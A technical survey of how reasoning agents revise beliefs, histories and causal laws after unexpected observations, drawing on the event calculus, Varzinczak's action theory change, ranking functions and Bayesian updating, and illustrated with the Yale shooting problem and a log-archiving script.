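The preference reverses because of inertia, not because a late shot is more doubtful than an early one. A gun that was empty at the start was also empty at every timepoint until the shot, and the formula adds a penalty for each of those timepoints, although the agent made only one mistake. An agent that divided time more finely would reverse its preference sooner, because the same wait would contain more timepoints.

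What an observer concludes from seeing the turkey alive also depends on when they look. For a shot at time 3, an observer who looks one step later assigns a penalty of 4 to "no shot" and 5 to "not loaded", and so believes that nobody fired. For an observer who looks three steps later, the penalties are 8 and 7, so they believe that the gun was empty.

Vašíček and colleagues represent time in a way that would remove part of the problem, although they designed it to keep large ranges of time from overwhelming the solver. Their steps correspond to events instead of clock ticks, and the solver works out separately how much time passes between them. If the cost formula counted these steps, an uneventful wait before the shot would add nothing to the cost of an empty gun, but unrelated events during the wait would still add to it.

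The agent's explanation also depends on which events the laws include. In the example, the only way to unload a gun is to fire it. If a programmer adds an Unload event, the agent can suppose that somebody unloaded the gun immediately before the shot. This explanation has a total of 5, with 2 for the added event, 1 for the gun and 2 for the turkey, which is the lowest total for any shot at time 3 or later. It also places the unloading as late as possible, since an earlier one would modify more facts. Friedman and Halpern found the same bias towards late events in the classic form of update, and it is no better justified here.

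### When the agent does not know whether the gun was loaded

The knowledge base so far specifies whether each fluent is true or false at time 0, which few real agents could know. Tsampanaki and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the agent considers several possible worlds, each with its own timeline. The agent believes a fluent is true at a given time if it is true in all these worlds, and false if it is false in all of them. Otherwise, it believes neither. Each fluent that is unknown at the start doubles the number of worlds. The actual world may not be among them, so the agent's beliefs can be false as well as incomplete.

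The cost formula gains a term with weight 1 for facts that change from unknown to known, and a term with weight 2 for facts that change from known to unknown. Suppose the agent knows about the shot at time 1 but not whether the gun was loaded, so it doesn't know whether the turkey survived. When it sees the turkey alive at time 3, it concludes that the gun was not loaded. This revision has a cost of 4, because the agent gains knowledge about the gun at times 0 and 1 and about the turkey at times 2 and 3. Concluding instead that there was no shot has a cost of 8, because the agent would have to remove an event and would also lose its belief that the gun was empty after the shot.

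Here too the result depends on when the shot occurs. For a shot at time s, "not loaded" has weight s + 3 and "no shot" still has weight 8, so the agent stops believing in the shot once s exceeds 5. This is a more serious fault than the reversal with complete knowledge, because here the observation contradicts nothing the agent believed. The agent had left open whether the gun was loaded, and it can infer from the living turkey that the gun was not. The AGM postulates require an agent to keep all its old beliefs in such a case, but with these weights an agent that has waited long enough needlessly gives up its belief in the shot.

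The method later appeared in a journal paper, *Revising event calculus theories to recover from unexpected observations* (Tsampanaki, Patkos and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents it for domains that are deterministic but only partly observable, and adds a web-based tool for testing the implementation.

### Protecting the record of events

Tsampanaki's thesis replaces the single sum with five levels of priority. The agent compares candidates on the first level and moves to the next only if they tie:

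1. Events added to or removed from the narrative.
2. Facts that change from known to unknown.
3. Ordinary facts that change their value.
4. Default facts that change their value. These are assumptions the agent made because it had no information, for example that a gun is normally loaded.
5. Facts that change from unknown to known.

Within each level, a change at time t carries a penalty of T − t + 1, where T is the time of the observation. An agent therefore needs a stronger reason to correct the distant past than to correct the last few moments.

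In the Yale example, removing the shot has a first-level penalty of 3, while "not loaded" has none, so "not loaded" is preferred. This holds no matter when the shot occurs, so the reversal disappears. The drawback is that no number of corrections to the starting state can outweigh one change to the narrative.

The empty archive shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent believes that the first server holds forty old logs. Its script runs at time 1, and at time 3 it finds the archive empty. Its laws also mention a clean-up job that empties the archive. Each log has two fluents, one for being on the server and one for being in the archive. The two ways of measuring change then give these costs:

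| History | Modified facts | Changed events | Cost with weights 1, 2, 2 | Cost on the thesis's first level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server held no old logs | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| The script never ran | 160 | 1 | 162 | 3 |
| The clean-up job ran at time 2 | 40 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

With the single sum, the agent suspects the clean-up job, so it has a reason to stop before it loses the logs on the next server. It has no such reason with the five levels, because it believes there were no old logs. Both measures are reasonable readings of "as little as possible", but neither depends on how often clean-up jobs run or how often a server has no old logs.

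Tsampanaki and colleagues suggest that designers could give individual fluents their own weights, for instance because changing them would have serious practical consequences. That could make an agent more careful, but it would also mix the question of what is true with the question of what is safe to assume. An agent that keeps believing a gun is loaded because the belief is safe no longer has an unbiased estimate of whether it is loaded, and it may need one for its next plan.

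### A gun that always jams

Under distribution shift, the important feature of the method is that it never revises the causal laws in Σ, whatever weights are chosen. Suppose a fault makes the gun jam every time. The true explanation is that shooting a loaded gun no longer kills, but this contradicts a law in Σ, so no revision candidate contains it.

After the first shot, at time 1, the agent uses the weights 1, 2, 2 and concludes that the gun was not loaded. It therefore loads the gun at time 4, fires at time 5 and finds the turkey still alive at time 7. To believe that the gun was empty again, it now has to remove the loading from its narrative. This revision has a total weight of 5, made up of 1 for the change to Loaded, 2 for the two changes to Alive and 2 for the removed event. Removing the shot instead has a total weight of 6, so the agent concludes that it never loaded the gun, although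 it did so itself three steps earlier. With the thesis's five levels, it would remove the shot because that is the more recent event. Either way, it still expects the next loaded shot to work. Believing that the gun is empty is also dangerous, since a jammed gun may have a live cartridge in it.

A medical example in the thesis has the same structure. An assistant treats a patient who has one of two diseases, each with its own cure, and assumes by default that the patient takes what it prescribes. It proposes the milder cure, for disease 1, and the patient stays ill. The assistant concludes that the patient has disease 2, which leaves the narrative unchanged. When the patient is still ill after it proposes the second cure, it concludes that the patient is unreliable and did not take the medicine. Tsampanaki also runs the example for a prototype assistant that is prone to system failures, with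 changes to the narrative moved to the lowest priority. That assistant concludes that it never proposed the second cure.

The agent does not consider in either run that the cure might not work. This is sensible for one patient. But if a resistant strain of disease 2 began to spread, it would record one patient after another as unreliable, and a doctor who relied on those records would look for the problem in the patients rather than in the cure.

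The rule that the agent changes nothing when no history fits gives no protection if the laws describe only the effects of events, because some history then always fits. The agent can suppose that the world began in the state it now observes and that nothing has happened since, with inertia preserving that state up to the present. This history may be very far-fetched, but it is still a candidate, so the agent can always revise the history instead of a faulty law.

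The agent can run out of candidate histories when a law makes an event happen by itself. Suppose the laws state that a clean-up job runs at two o'clock every night and empties the archive. Somebody switches the job off, and at the next timepoint the agent sees a file in the archive. No starting state or narrative can produce that file, so the agent keeps its old knowledge base, which still implies that the archive is empty. In a similar position, Hunter and Delgrande's agent discards whichever observation it considers less reliable, whereas this agent always discards the newest. A surprise that no history can explain is valuable because it shows that either the observation or the background knowledge is wrong. The published method does not report such surprises to a person, but a designer could add this.

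Even without a shift, each occasional failure leads to a false correction of the history. The framework assumes that actions are deterministic, so a gun that misfires one time in twenty fits its laws no better than one that always jams.

### When the laws deserve protection

Tsampanaki and colleagues protect the laws to avoid the problem of learning a domain from observations, which they place outside the scope of their work and other researchers treat separately. According to *XLOG* (2026), experts traditionally write event calculus rules by hand, but some systems learn them from data. *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, for example, presents a method for revising such rules as new evidence arrives. A single surprise is also a poor reason to rewrite a law. One living turkey is compatible with many new laws about guns, and choosing the wrong one would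 do far more harm to later plans than a wrong belief about one gun on one afternoon.

Assuming that the causal laws are fixed is therefore sound when they are much more reliable than the record of events. The rules of chess are an extreme case. A player who returns to the board and finds a bishop missing should suspect that they forgot a move or that someone took the piece, not that bishops can disappear on their own. A similar case is a well-tested machine operating within its tested range, in a building where people come and go unobserved.

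Causal laws can be wrong even when they are written carefully. Vašíček and colleagues describe an earlier project that used the event calculus to analyse the specification of a real safety-critical system and found several inconsistencies and a safety violation in the specification itself. An agent that had taken its laws from that document and protected them from revision could not have corrected them from experience.

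Repetition is the clearest sign that the assumption has failed. Suppose that one server in twenty has no old logs, independently of the others. An agent that finds one empty archive can reasonably conclude that the server had no old logs at the start. If it explains five empty archives in a row this way, it is assuming a coincidence with a probability of about one in three million. The cost formula cannot account for this, because it adds up the five corrections but has no value for changing a law to compare with the total.

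## Revising the action laws themselves

An agent that keeps finding empty archives will keep blaming the servers unless it can change its law about the script. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2010) works out how to make such changes, using the example of an agent that buys coffee from a machine. The agent believes that coffee is always hot, that buying uses up a token and gives it a coffee, and that it can buy whenever it has a token. Each belief can be wrong. The coffee may be cold. The machine may run out of cups, so the coffee spills over the shelf and the agent gets no drink. In a blackout, the agent can't buy anything, even with a token.

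### Weakening a law

Varzinczak distinguishes three types of law. In the notation below, [buy]ψ means that ψ is true after every purchase, and ⟨buy⟩⊤ means that a purchase is possible.

- A static law restricts which states can exist: coffee → hot.
- An effect law gives the result of an action: token → [buy]hot.
- An executability law guarantees that an action is possible: token → ⟨buy⟩⊤.

Together, the laws describe a transition model, which one can draw as a diagram with a point for each possible state and an arrow for each possible purchase. Three facts (token, coffee, hot) would allow eight states, but the static law excludes the two with cold coffee. Three of the remaining six include a token. One arrow leads from each of these to the state where the agent has hot coffee and no token, and no arrows leave the other three states.

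To give up a law, the agent keeps this diagram and adds a second one, changed only as much as needed to make the law fail. It then considers both diagrams possible, so it no longer believes the law but doesn't believe the law is false either.

After the blackout, the agent has to weaken the executability law. The second diagram therefore lacks the arrow from one of the states with a token. There are three such states, so the agent can weaken the law in three ways.

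When the cups run out, the agent has to weaken the effect law, so the second diagram gains an arrow from a token state to a state without a hot drink. In that state, the agent might still have its token or might have lost it. Varzinczak's definition selects the state without the token, because an arrow to the other state would also weaken the law that the machine takes the token. The agent has no reason to doubt that law just because a cup is missing.

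When the coffee is cold, the agent has to weaken the static law. The second diagram gains a state with cold coffee, but no arrows to or from it. The agent now accepts that cold coffee can exist, although no purchase in the diagram leads to it, and believes it can't buy anything while holding a cold coffee. Varzinczak defends this as caution, because an agent that learns a state is possible hasn't learned what actions do there. The paper also proves that no minimal-change method for static laws can always preserve every effect law and every executability law.

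Varzinczak compares changes by inclusion, whereas Dalal's distance counts them. Suppose one arrow leaves the first of two states and two arrows leave the second. Counting would always place the exception in the first state because that removes fewer arrows, even though the number of arrows has nothing to do with where the action fails. Comparing by inclusion keeps both options.

### What the algorithms return

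Varzinczak gives an algorithm for each type of law, which edits the written laws to match the new diagrams. For the blackout, one of the three results replaces the old executability law with

(token ∧ (coffee ∨ hot)) → ⟨buy⟩⊤

This version guarantees a purchase only when the agent already has a hot drink. One of the other two results makes an exception for an agent already holding coffee, and the other for an agent holding some other hot drink. The algorithm returns all three, and the knowledge engineer who maintains the agent's laws picks one. An agent that was empty-handed in the blackout needs the version shown. But the agent has no fluent for electricity, so it loses the guarantee for every purchase it makes without a hot drink, even when the power is on.

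Each result makes an exception for exactly one complete state of the world. With ten more independent yes-or-no facts in the agent's language, there would be 3,072 results instead of three. Most would tie the exception to irrelevant details, such as whether the door was open. If the agent with the log servers weakened its law this way, the law would no longer guarantee its effect under the exact conditions on the first server, but would still guarantee it on a second server that differed only in how full its disk was.

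The algorithms match the diagrams only if the theory is modular, which means that the static laws alone imply everything the whole theory implies about which states are possible. Suppose an engineer writes that the agent can always buy, and also that it can't buy without a token. Together these laws imply that the agent always has a token, although the static laws alone do not. Earlier algorithms by Herzig and Varzinczak find such hidden consequences, and the theory needs to be checked only once because later changes preserve modularity. The theory must also state or imply which facts each action does not change. The logical tests can take exponential time, so Varzinczak expects engineers to revise theories offline.

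Varzinczak's *How Do I Revise My Agent's Action Theory?* treats the reverse problem, adding a law, in the same framework. Suppose the agent learns that buying uses up its token. Varzinczak makes this law true by removing only the arrows that lead from one token state to another, because a discovery about an action should not change which states can exist. Deleting the token from every state where the law fails would also make the law true, but only trivially, because the agent would then believe that it never has a token.

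### How far one failure should generalise

In 2020, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, in *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, gave the designer control over how much an agent concludes from a failure. They work in the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation is a starting state followed by a sequence of actions. Their robot tries to pick things up, and its law has room for exceptions:

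Held(x) after action a ⟺ (a = pickup(x) and no exception applies) or Held(x) before a

Each exception contains an abnormality marker, a statement that the robot assumes is false until it has evidence to the contrary. The designer can choose from three patterns:

- A one-time exception covers a single attempt, identified by the object and everything the robot did beforehand.
- An exceptional object is one that the robot can never pick up.
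- An exceptional class covers every object with some property, such as being slippery.

The designer gives each marker a weight. In the example, the weights are 2 for a one-time exception, 3 for an exceptional object and 4 for the class of slippery objects. The robot adds up the weights of the true markers in each situation that fits its observations. It then believes whatever holds in all the situations with the lowest total.

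The robot tries to pick up a cup twice and then a dish, checking after each attempt whether it is holding anything. Each time, its hand is empty.

| Failures so far | Best explanation | Weight | Nearest rival | Law the robot now believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No exceptions | 0 | | It will hold anything it tries to pick up |
| Cup | A one-time exception | 2 | The cup is exceptional (3) | The same, except for that one attempt |
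| Cup twice | The cup is exceptional | 3 | Two one-time exceptions (4), or slippery objects (4) | It will hold anything except the cup |
| Cup twice, dish once | Slippery objects are exceptional | 4 | The cup is exceptional, plus a one-time exception for the dish (5) | It will hold anything that is not slippery |

The robot assumes, without having observed it, that the cup and dish are slippery, because one marker is then enough to explain all three failures and being slippery has no weight of its own.

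The final law is wrong, since in the example's actual world the robot can't pick up anything. More failures may not correct it. If a book also stays on the table, the robot can suppose that the book is slippery too, which adds nothing to the total. Even if the robot could feel that the book was dry, it would only add another exception for the book, because the designer did not provide a marker for "picking up never works". Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to anticipate the possible exceptions and that no general principle of induction supplies them.

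The weights also determine how much damage an agent does before it generalises. Suppose the agent with the log servers lists the old logs on each server before running its script, so an empty archive can't mean that there was nothing to move. Its designer gives a weight of 2 to a chance failure, 3 to a faulty server and 4 to a fault on every server with the latest upgrade. The agent can't tell which servers have the upgrade. After one empty archive, it concludes that the script failed by chance. After two on different servers, two chance failures and a faulty upgrade both have a total of 4, so it can't decide between them. It blames the upgrade only after a third server's archive is empty. If the upgrade had a weight of 1, the agent would have blamed it after the first.

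Counting markers keeps one failure from undermining unrelated laws. *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2018) introduced counting partly to fix a flaw in an earlier method, in which an agent that held two unrelated default beliefs would lose both on learning that one was false. An agent that revised its action laws with the earlier method might stop trusting its compression tool because its archiving script had failed.

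The markers in the pick-up example never change, which causes trouble after a distribution shift. Suppose the robot could also put things down, and had lifted the cup many times before its gripper broke. Those successes rule out the beliefs that it can never lift the cup and that the cup belongs to a class it can never lift. The robot would have to treat every later failure with the cup as another one-time exception. A designer could add a marker for a fault that begins and then persists, but would have to anticipate that kind of fault. Klassen and colleagues' earlier framework allows markers to change, so it could also represent a broken gripper.

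### Learning a law nobody wrote

Molineaux and Aha (2014), in *Learning Unknown Event Models*, built an agent called FoolMeTwice that could add events its designer had left out. It is an early example of an agent learning from surprise in this way, and it worked in four steps:

1. It compared each observation with what its plan predicted.
2. If they differed, it searched for a history that would explain the difference. Adding or removing a known event, or changing an assumption about the starting state, had a cost of 1. The agent could also insert a "patch", an unexplained change in a single fact, at a cost of 10.
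3. If the cheapest history contained a patch, the agent concluded that an unknown event had occurred. It then looked for conditions that were true at some point when the event could have happened, and never true at other times.
4. It added an event with those conditions and that effect to its model, for use in later plans.

Molineaux and Aha illustrate this with *The Princess Bride*, in which Buttercup sinks into sand. From her sinking, the agent could learn that Buttercup starts to sink in any sandy place. The learned event applies to other sandy places, but only to Buttercup. If a learned event later failed to occur when expected, the agent could abandon it at a cost of 5 and learn a new one.

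They tested FoolMeTwice in two simulations, each with one event missing from the agent's model. In Satellites, three satellites with twelve instruments had to photograph five targets, and a lens broke if the target was too bright. Turning a satellite took one unit of time and repairing a lens took ten. The agent could not see brightness directly, but bright objects caused a flare while it calibrated the instrument. In MudWorld, a robot crossed a six-by-six grid where each square had a 40% chance of being muddy. The robot moved at half speed through mud, which it could detect only from a neighbouring square.

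In each of ten runs per simulation, the agent trained on five scenarios, and Molineaux and Aha measured how long it took to complete 25 test scenarios. Training on just one scenario made a statistically significant difference, and training on all five gave the agent more than 90% of the improvement it would have had from knowing the missing event from the start. But the events were deterministic, and Molineaux and Aha compared FoolMeTwice only with versions of itself.

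The method improves on protecting the laws completely, because it lets the agent conclude, with a penalty, that its model is incomplete. Still, FoolMeTwice ranks up to nine ordinary corrections ahead of a single patch, and it explains each scenario separately. If every server were a new scenario, it could explain each empty archive by a missing batch of old logs, with a penalty of 1 each time, and never learn anything about the script. Molineaux and Aha note that an incorrect explanation can make the agent miss an opportunity to learn. The agent may also make the opposite mistake and invent an event when its model was complete, if the search runs out of time.

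Researchers have also learned event calculus rules from large amounts of data. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2016), in *Online Learning of Event Definitions*, present a system that reads a stream of observations once and was designed for tasks such as recognising people's activities. To decide when it has seen enough to judge a rule, it uses the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an average over n examples is likely to be from the true average. For scores between 0 and 1, the margin is

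ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the acceptable risk of error. With a 5% risk, 100 examples give a margin of about 0.12 and 1,000 give about 0.04. This protects a sound rule from a few odd cases, but an agent can't wait for a hundred examples if each one destroys a server's logs. *Online Learning Probabilistic Event Calculus Theories in Answer Set Programming* (2021) extends this line of work to probabilistic rules, which can survive an occasional exception.

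At the other extreme, *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes its rules after a single error. The agent predicts the next state after every action. It adds rules to explain any change it did not predict, and deletes the rules responsible for predicting a change that did not happen. The rules refer to relations between objects, such as one square being next to another, and the agent can invent new concepts to keep the rules short.

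They tested the agent on a grid from the game environment MiniHack, where it has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent died in its first episode, learned from that one death that lava kills wherever it is, and reached the goal in its second episode. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, first succeeded in episode 129. By step 23 the agent had settled on 43 rules, which also worked on a larger grid without further training.

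This speed depends on the world being deterministic and the agent seeing everything in it. If a correct script failed one time in twenty because of the network, the agent would delete its rule for the script after the first failure and relearn it after the next success.

### Language models that write the laws

Since the mid-2020s, many researchers have had language models write an agent's causal model as a program. This program, called a code world model, predicts the next state from the current state and the action. In *Schema* (2026), for example, the language model stays fixed, and the agent accumulates knowledge by revising the program. People can inspect each change and replay it against earlier observations, which is difficult with a neural world model.

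A language model can choose between repairs using background knowledge that Varzinczak's algorithms lack. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives language models a faulty set of action laws in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The models infer what each action should do, partly from its name, and propose repairs that add or remove one precondition or effect. A model can guess from the name "buy coffee" that the door doesn't matter. But the instructions forbid new predicates, so the models can't add a fluent for electricity if the original laws lack one.

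Background knowledge does not guarantee the right mechanism. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested code world models on a two-joint robot arm. With three different language models, every baseline method wrote a program that moved the fingertip directly, as if it were a free-floating point, although only the joints can move it. The paper proposes having the language model write a library of 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it sees any environment. The library is broader than a list of exceptions for one robot, but the agent still cannot easily learn mechanisms that no person or model thought of in advance.

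Repairs can also be too optimistic. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026), most work on changing the actions in a planning model aims to make a task solvable. This is a sensible goal for an engineer who knows the task can be done, but an agent with the same goal could end up believing whatever its plan requires. For example, it could make the log task solvable again by assuming that the archiving script works on the second try, but testing that assumption could destroy another server's logs.

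Some newer agents separate noticing an error from deciding what to change. *OPINE-World* (2026), an agent that learns the rules of unfamiliar games, stops its plan when a prediction fails and briefly collects related counterexamples before repairing its program. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a robot's programming agent repairs its code after failed predictions only during development. Once the robot is working, it responds to a failed prediction by going back and repeating a step, such as reopening a drawer that has been pushed shut. It does this only for predictions that have passed tests with deliberate faults. Repeating the step makes sense if somebody has bumped the drawer, but if the drawer's catch had broken, the robot might reopen it again and again.

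An agent can also postpone choosing a repair. In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) simulated 24 two-stage devices. Each stage works only for certain combinations of four on-off settings. The agent starts with a wrong rule for each stage and sees six results before it has to act. On one device, 20 corrected rules for the first stage and nine for the second still fitted the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed one rule for each stage.

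An agent that gave half its confidence to GPT-6 Astra's rule and spread the rest evenly over all the rules that fitted had costs 2.14% lower than one that relied on GPT-6 Astra's rule alone. When the agents also learned from their ordinary work, treating all the fitting rules as equally likely led to lower costs than favouring GPT-6 Astra's. These savings are small, and most came from a few devices. However, the agent always had a backup that completed the task at a fixed cost, so a wrong rule could waste effort but never cause lasting damage. Considering several rules should matter more when one of them predicts that the next run will delete files.

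### Generalising too little or too much

An agent that generalises too little after a shift repeats its failure. It treats a changed script as a run of bad luck, or makes an exception for one server at a time. Further failures will eventually expose this mistake, provided the agent's language can express the broader fault.

An agent that generalises too much discards sound laws and may never discover the mistake. If it decides after one dropped connection that its script never works, it has no reason to run the script again, so it won't see the successes that would correct this belief. It may also switch to a substitute it knows less well. Weakening a law, as Varzinczak does, is less risky than replacing it with its opposite, because the agent still thinks the script might work and so has a reason to test it.

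A good test separates a narrow explanation from a broad one at little risk. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues suggest that future agents could check a rule by deliberately bringing about its conditions, which for the lava rule would mean stepping into lava again. To test the script, the agent could create a worthless file, give it an old date and run the script on a folder containing only that file. If the file disappears, chance becomes a much weaker explanation. If it arrives in the archive, the script works at least under those conditions, although the first server may still have a fault of its own.

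When there is no easy test, the agent can decide whether to continue without first settling how far the failure generalises. Suppose losing a server's logs would be a thousand times as bad as waiting for a colleague to read the script, and the colleague would find any fault. The agent should then wait if it thinks the script has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting the next server's logs.

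## Adopting the most plausible explanation

An agent can judge an explanation by how likely it is, rather than by how many beliefs or laws it would change. In *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, Boutilier describes an agent that first finds the most plausible event that could have produced what it observed, then predicts that event's other effects.

In one example, a warehouse control agent expects several trucks, and truck A does not arrive. Snow on Route 1 or a breakdown would explain this. If snow is more plausible, the agent concludes that it snowed and predicts that trucks B and D, which use the same road, will also be late. It can then change the staffing. If B arrives on time, snow is no longer a good explanation, and the agent stops expecting D to be late.

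The best explanation can depend on facts the agent doesn't know. Suppose a company's database shows that Fred earns $40,000, but not whether he works in Purchasing or Finance. His salary then rises to $50,000. If he works in Purchasing, a raise of that size is more plausible than a promotion, but if he works in Finance, a promotion is more plausible. The database should therefore record that Fred has a new job grade if he works in Finance and his old one if he works in Purchasing.

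This version can explain an observation only by an event. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, also lets the agent question its beliefs about the starting state. An explanation now has three parts, each with a rank of 0 if it is among the most plausible options and a higher number if it is less plausible:

rank of explanation = rank of starting state + rank of event + rank of outcome

For example, a woman believes she left her book on the patio (rank 0), though she may have left it indoors (rank 1). It is most plausible that nothing happens (rank 0), less plausible that it rains (rank 1), and least plausible that somebody turns on the sprinkler (rank 2). Both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, but only rain reaches the patio. She then sees that the grass is wet.

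| Explanation | Rank | State of the book |
|---|---|---|
| Book on the patio, rain | 0 + 1 = 1 | Wet |
| Book on the patio, sprinkler | 0 + 2 = 2 | Dry |
| Book indoors, rain | 1 + 1 = 2 | Dry |
| Book indoors, sprinkler | 1 + 2 = 3 | Dry |

She concludes that it rained and that her book is wet. If somebody tells her that the book is dry, two explanations tie at rank 2, and she no longer knows where she left it. If the sprinkler had rank 3, she would conclude that the book had been indoors all along. She compares a missed event with a mistaken starting belief on a single scale. Hunter and Delgrande also add up ranks in a generalisation of their earlier method, which lets an agent conclude that an action it thought had happened never did.

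### Ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced these ranks in 1988. A ranking function κ gives each possible world a whole number, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it, and gives at least one world the rank 0. The ranks of statements follow from the ranks of worlds:

κ(A) = the lowest rank of any world in which A is true

κ(A | B) = κ(A and B) − κ(B)

The agent believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0.

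Numerical ranks hold more information than an ordering does. Hunter's *Ranking Functions for Belief Change* gives the example of an agent that needs two reports that a light is on before it changes its mind. The first report brings "on" closer to "off" without changing their order, so an agent that stored only the order would have no record of that report.

*Belief Revision II* (Huber, 2013) uses ranks to model how a woman called Sophia revises her beliefs after two surprises. She believes that weather forecasts are always reliable and that Wednesday will be sunny. On Monday, she learns that the forecast is for rain on Tuesday and Wednesday, so she expects rain on Wednesday. But Tuesday is sunny. Spohn's rule for new evidence shifts the ranks of all the worlds that fit the evidence by one amount and the ranks of all the others by another, which preserves the differences in rank within each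 group. When Sophia applies the rule, she stops believing that forecasts are always reliable and goes back to expecting sun on Wednesday. Her belief about forecasts is a general law, much like an agent's law about its script, and the rule can revise it in the same way as a belief about a single day.

*Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) interprets ranks as orders of magnitude of probability. If rank 1 stands for a small probability ε, rank 2 stands for ε² and rank 3 for ε³. Adding ranks corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and taking the lowest rank corresponds to adding them, because the largest probability dominates the sum.

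They apply ranks to causal networks, diagrams in which an arrow leads from each cause to its direct effects. The rank of a world is the sum, over all the variables, of how surprising each value is given its direct causes:

κ(world) = Σ κ(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

The arrows prevent false connections. Earlier methods could start from just two rules, that turning the key starts a car and that turning it with a dead battery doesn't. They then inferred that the battery was fine whenever somebody turned the key, but not when nobody did.

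Like structural equations, the network distinguishes observing something from causing it. Suppose leaving the headlights on all night has rank 1 and reliably kills the battery, while a battery that dies for any other reason has rank 2. If a driver finds the battery dead, "lights on" has a total of 1 and "lights off" a total of 2, so the driver concludes that the lights were on. But if a mechanic drained the battery on purpose, Goldszmidt and Pearl remove the battery's term from the sum. The total is then 1 for "lights on" and 0 for "lights off", so the driver has no reason to suspect the lights.

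The method also avoids classic update's bias towards late events. If a gun was loaded at the start and is unloaded at the end, the agent concludes only that it became unloaded at some point in between.

A disadvantage of ranks is that they don't capture how small probabilities add up. Suppose each of the twelve servers independently has a 5% chance of producing an empty archive, which the agent represents as rank 1. "At least one archive will be empty" then also has rank 1, so the agent believes that all twelve will contain files, although the probability of that is only 54%.

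### The empty archive in probabilities

Boutilier's agent takes the plausibility of events and outcomes as given, and Boutilier largely leaves open how it should revise them. Bayesian updating offers a way to do this, by treating each version of the causal model as a hypothesis. The agent gives every candidate model M a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observation under that model, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

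P(M | observation) ∝ P(observation | M) × P(M)

Suppose the agent with the log servers considers two models. In one, the script is unchanged, and in the other, somebody has changed it so that it usually deletes the files it should move. The agent gives the changed script a prior probability of 1%. An empty archive has a probability of 5% if the script is unchanged, since some servers have no old logs and connections sometimes drop, and 90% if it is changed. These figures apply independently to each new batch of files. After one empty archive, the probability that the script has changed is

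(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

Each further empty archive multiplies the odds of a changed script by 0.90/0.05 = 18. The table also shows results for an agent that starts with a prior of 0.01%.

| Empty archives in a row | Changed script, prior 1% | Changed script, prior 0.01% | Batches lost if the script deletes files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.2% | 1 |
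| 2 | 77% | 3% | 2 |
| 3 | 98% | 37% | 3 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 91% | 4 |

Going from 15% to 98% takes only two more trials, but if the script deletes files, those trials destroy two more servers' logs. The agent with the lower prior has to lose four batches, a third of the total, before it is 91% sure. Testing the script on a worthless file instead would risk almost nothing.

Ranks give a rougher version of the same calculation. To the nearest power of ten, a changed script has rank 2, and an empty archive has rank 1 if the script is unchanged and rank 0 if it has changed. After one empty archive, the agent believes that the script is unchanged, because that explanation has rank 1 and a changed script has rank 2. After two, the ranks are equal and the agent has no opinion. After three, it believes that the script has changed.

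These figures depend heavily on the batches being independent. Suppose the agent adds a third model, also with a prior of 1%, in which the script works but a colleague cleared the old logs from every server last week. After three empty archives, the clear-out has a probability of 57% and a changed script only 42%. Running the script again would hardly help, because both models predict another empty archive. Listing the old logs on the next server before running the script would distinguish the two models, since finding any would rule out the clear-out.

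### Agreement and disagreement with minimal change

If "closest" means "most plausible", as the closest-worlds result allows, then making the minimal change and adopting the most plausible explanation are the same rule. Huber notes that ranking functions also satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's conditions for repeated revision. Friedman and Halpern show that an agent can do both revision and update by conditioning on its prior plausibilities, so the two differ mainly in what the agent found plausible at the start.

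Boutilier proves that explaining observations by events gives a closest-worlds update under two assumptions. The first is that "nothing happened" is always the most plausible event. The second is that every observation has some explanation, if necessary a "miracle", an event that could lead to any outcome but is less plausible than every other event. Boutilier doubts that either assumption holds in general. Where change is normal, an agent shouldn't assume that everything has stayed the same just because an observation fits what it already believed. And if only a miracle could explain an observation, the agent may have been wrong about the starting state.

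The two rules can disagree when distance means the number of altered facts, as it does for Dalal. Counting is a good guide to plausibility if the agent's n beliefs are all equally likely to be wrong, independently of each other. If each is wrong with probability q, a world in which k particular beliefs are wrong and the rest are right has probability

qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For any q below one half, this probability falls as k rises, so the world with the fewest changes is also the most probable. Beliefs with different error rates would need different weights, and a count would not work for beliefs that tend to be wrong together.

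A breakdown affects one truck, while snow affects every truck on the route, so blaming snow means changing more beliefs. An agent that minimised the number of changed beliefs would therefore blame a breakdown even in a blizzard. Boutilier argues against methods that assume as little change as possible, because a plausible cause can bring drastic changes.

Another example is the server that the event calculus agent expected to hold forty old logs. When the agent counted modified facts, it blamed a clean-up job, because doubting forty logs at several timepoints meant modifying many more facts. Suppose that 5% of servers have no old logs and that the clean-up job interferes with one run in 500. The absence of old logs is then 25 times as likely as interference from the clean-up job, however many logs the agent had expected. The plausibility rule gives the better explanation here, but only if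 those two rates are roughly right.

### Where the ordering comes from

Delgrande and Levesque, in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions*, mention the common criticism that nobody knows where the numbers in probabilistic methods come from. They prefer ranks, partly because people don't normally consider that a light switch might fail until the room stays dark. In their example, an agent knows that a light is on, toggles the switch twice and finds the light off. Each failed toggle has rank 1, so the agent concludes that one toggle failed but can't tell which. If the agent had also given rank 1 to the light being off at the start, it would consider that possible too, but it would not if it had given that rank 2.

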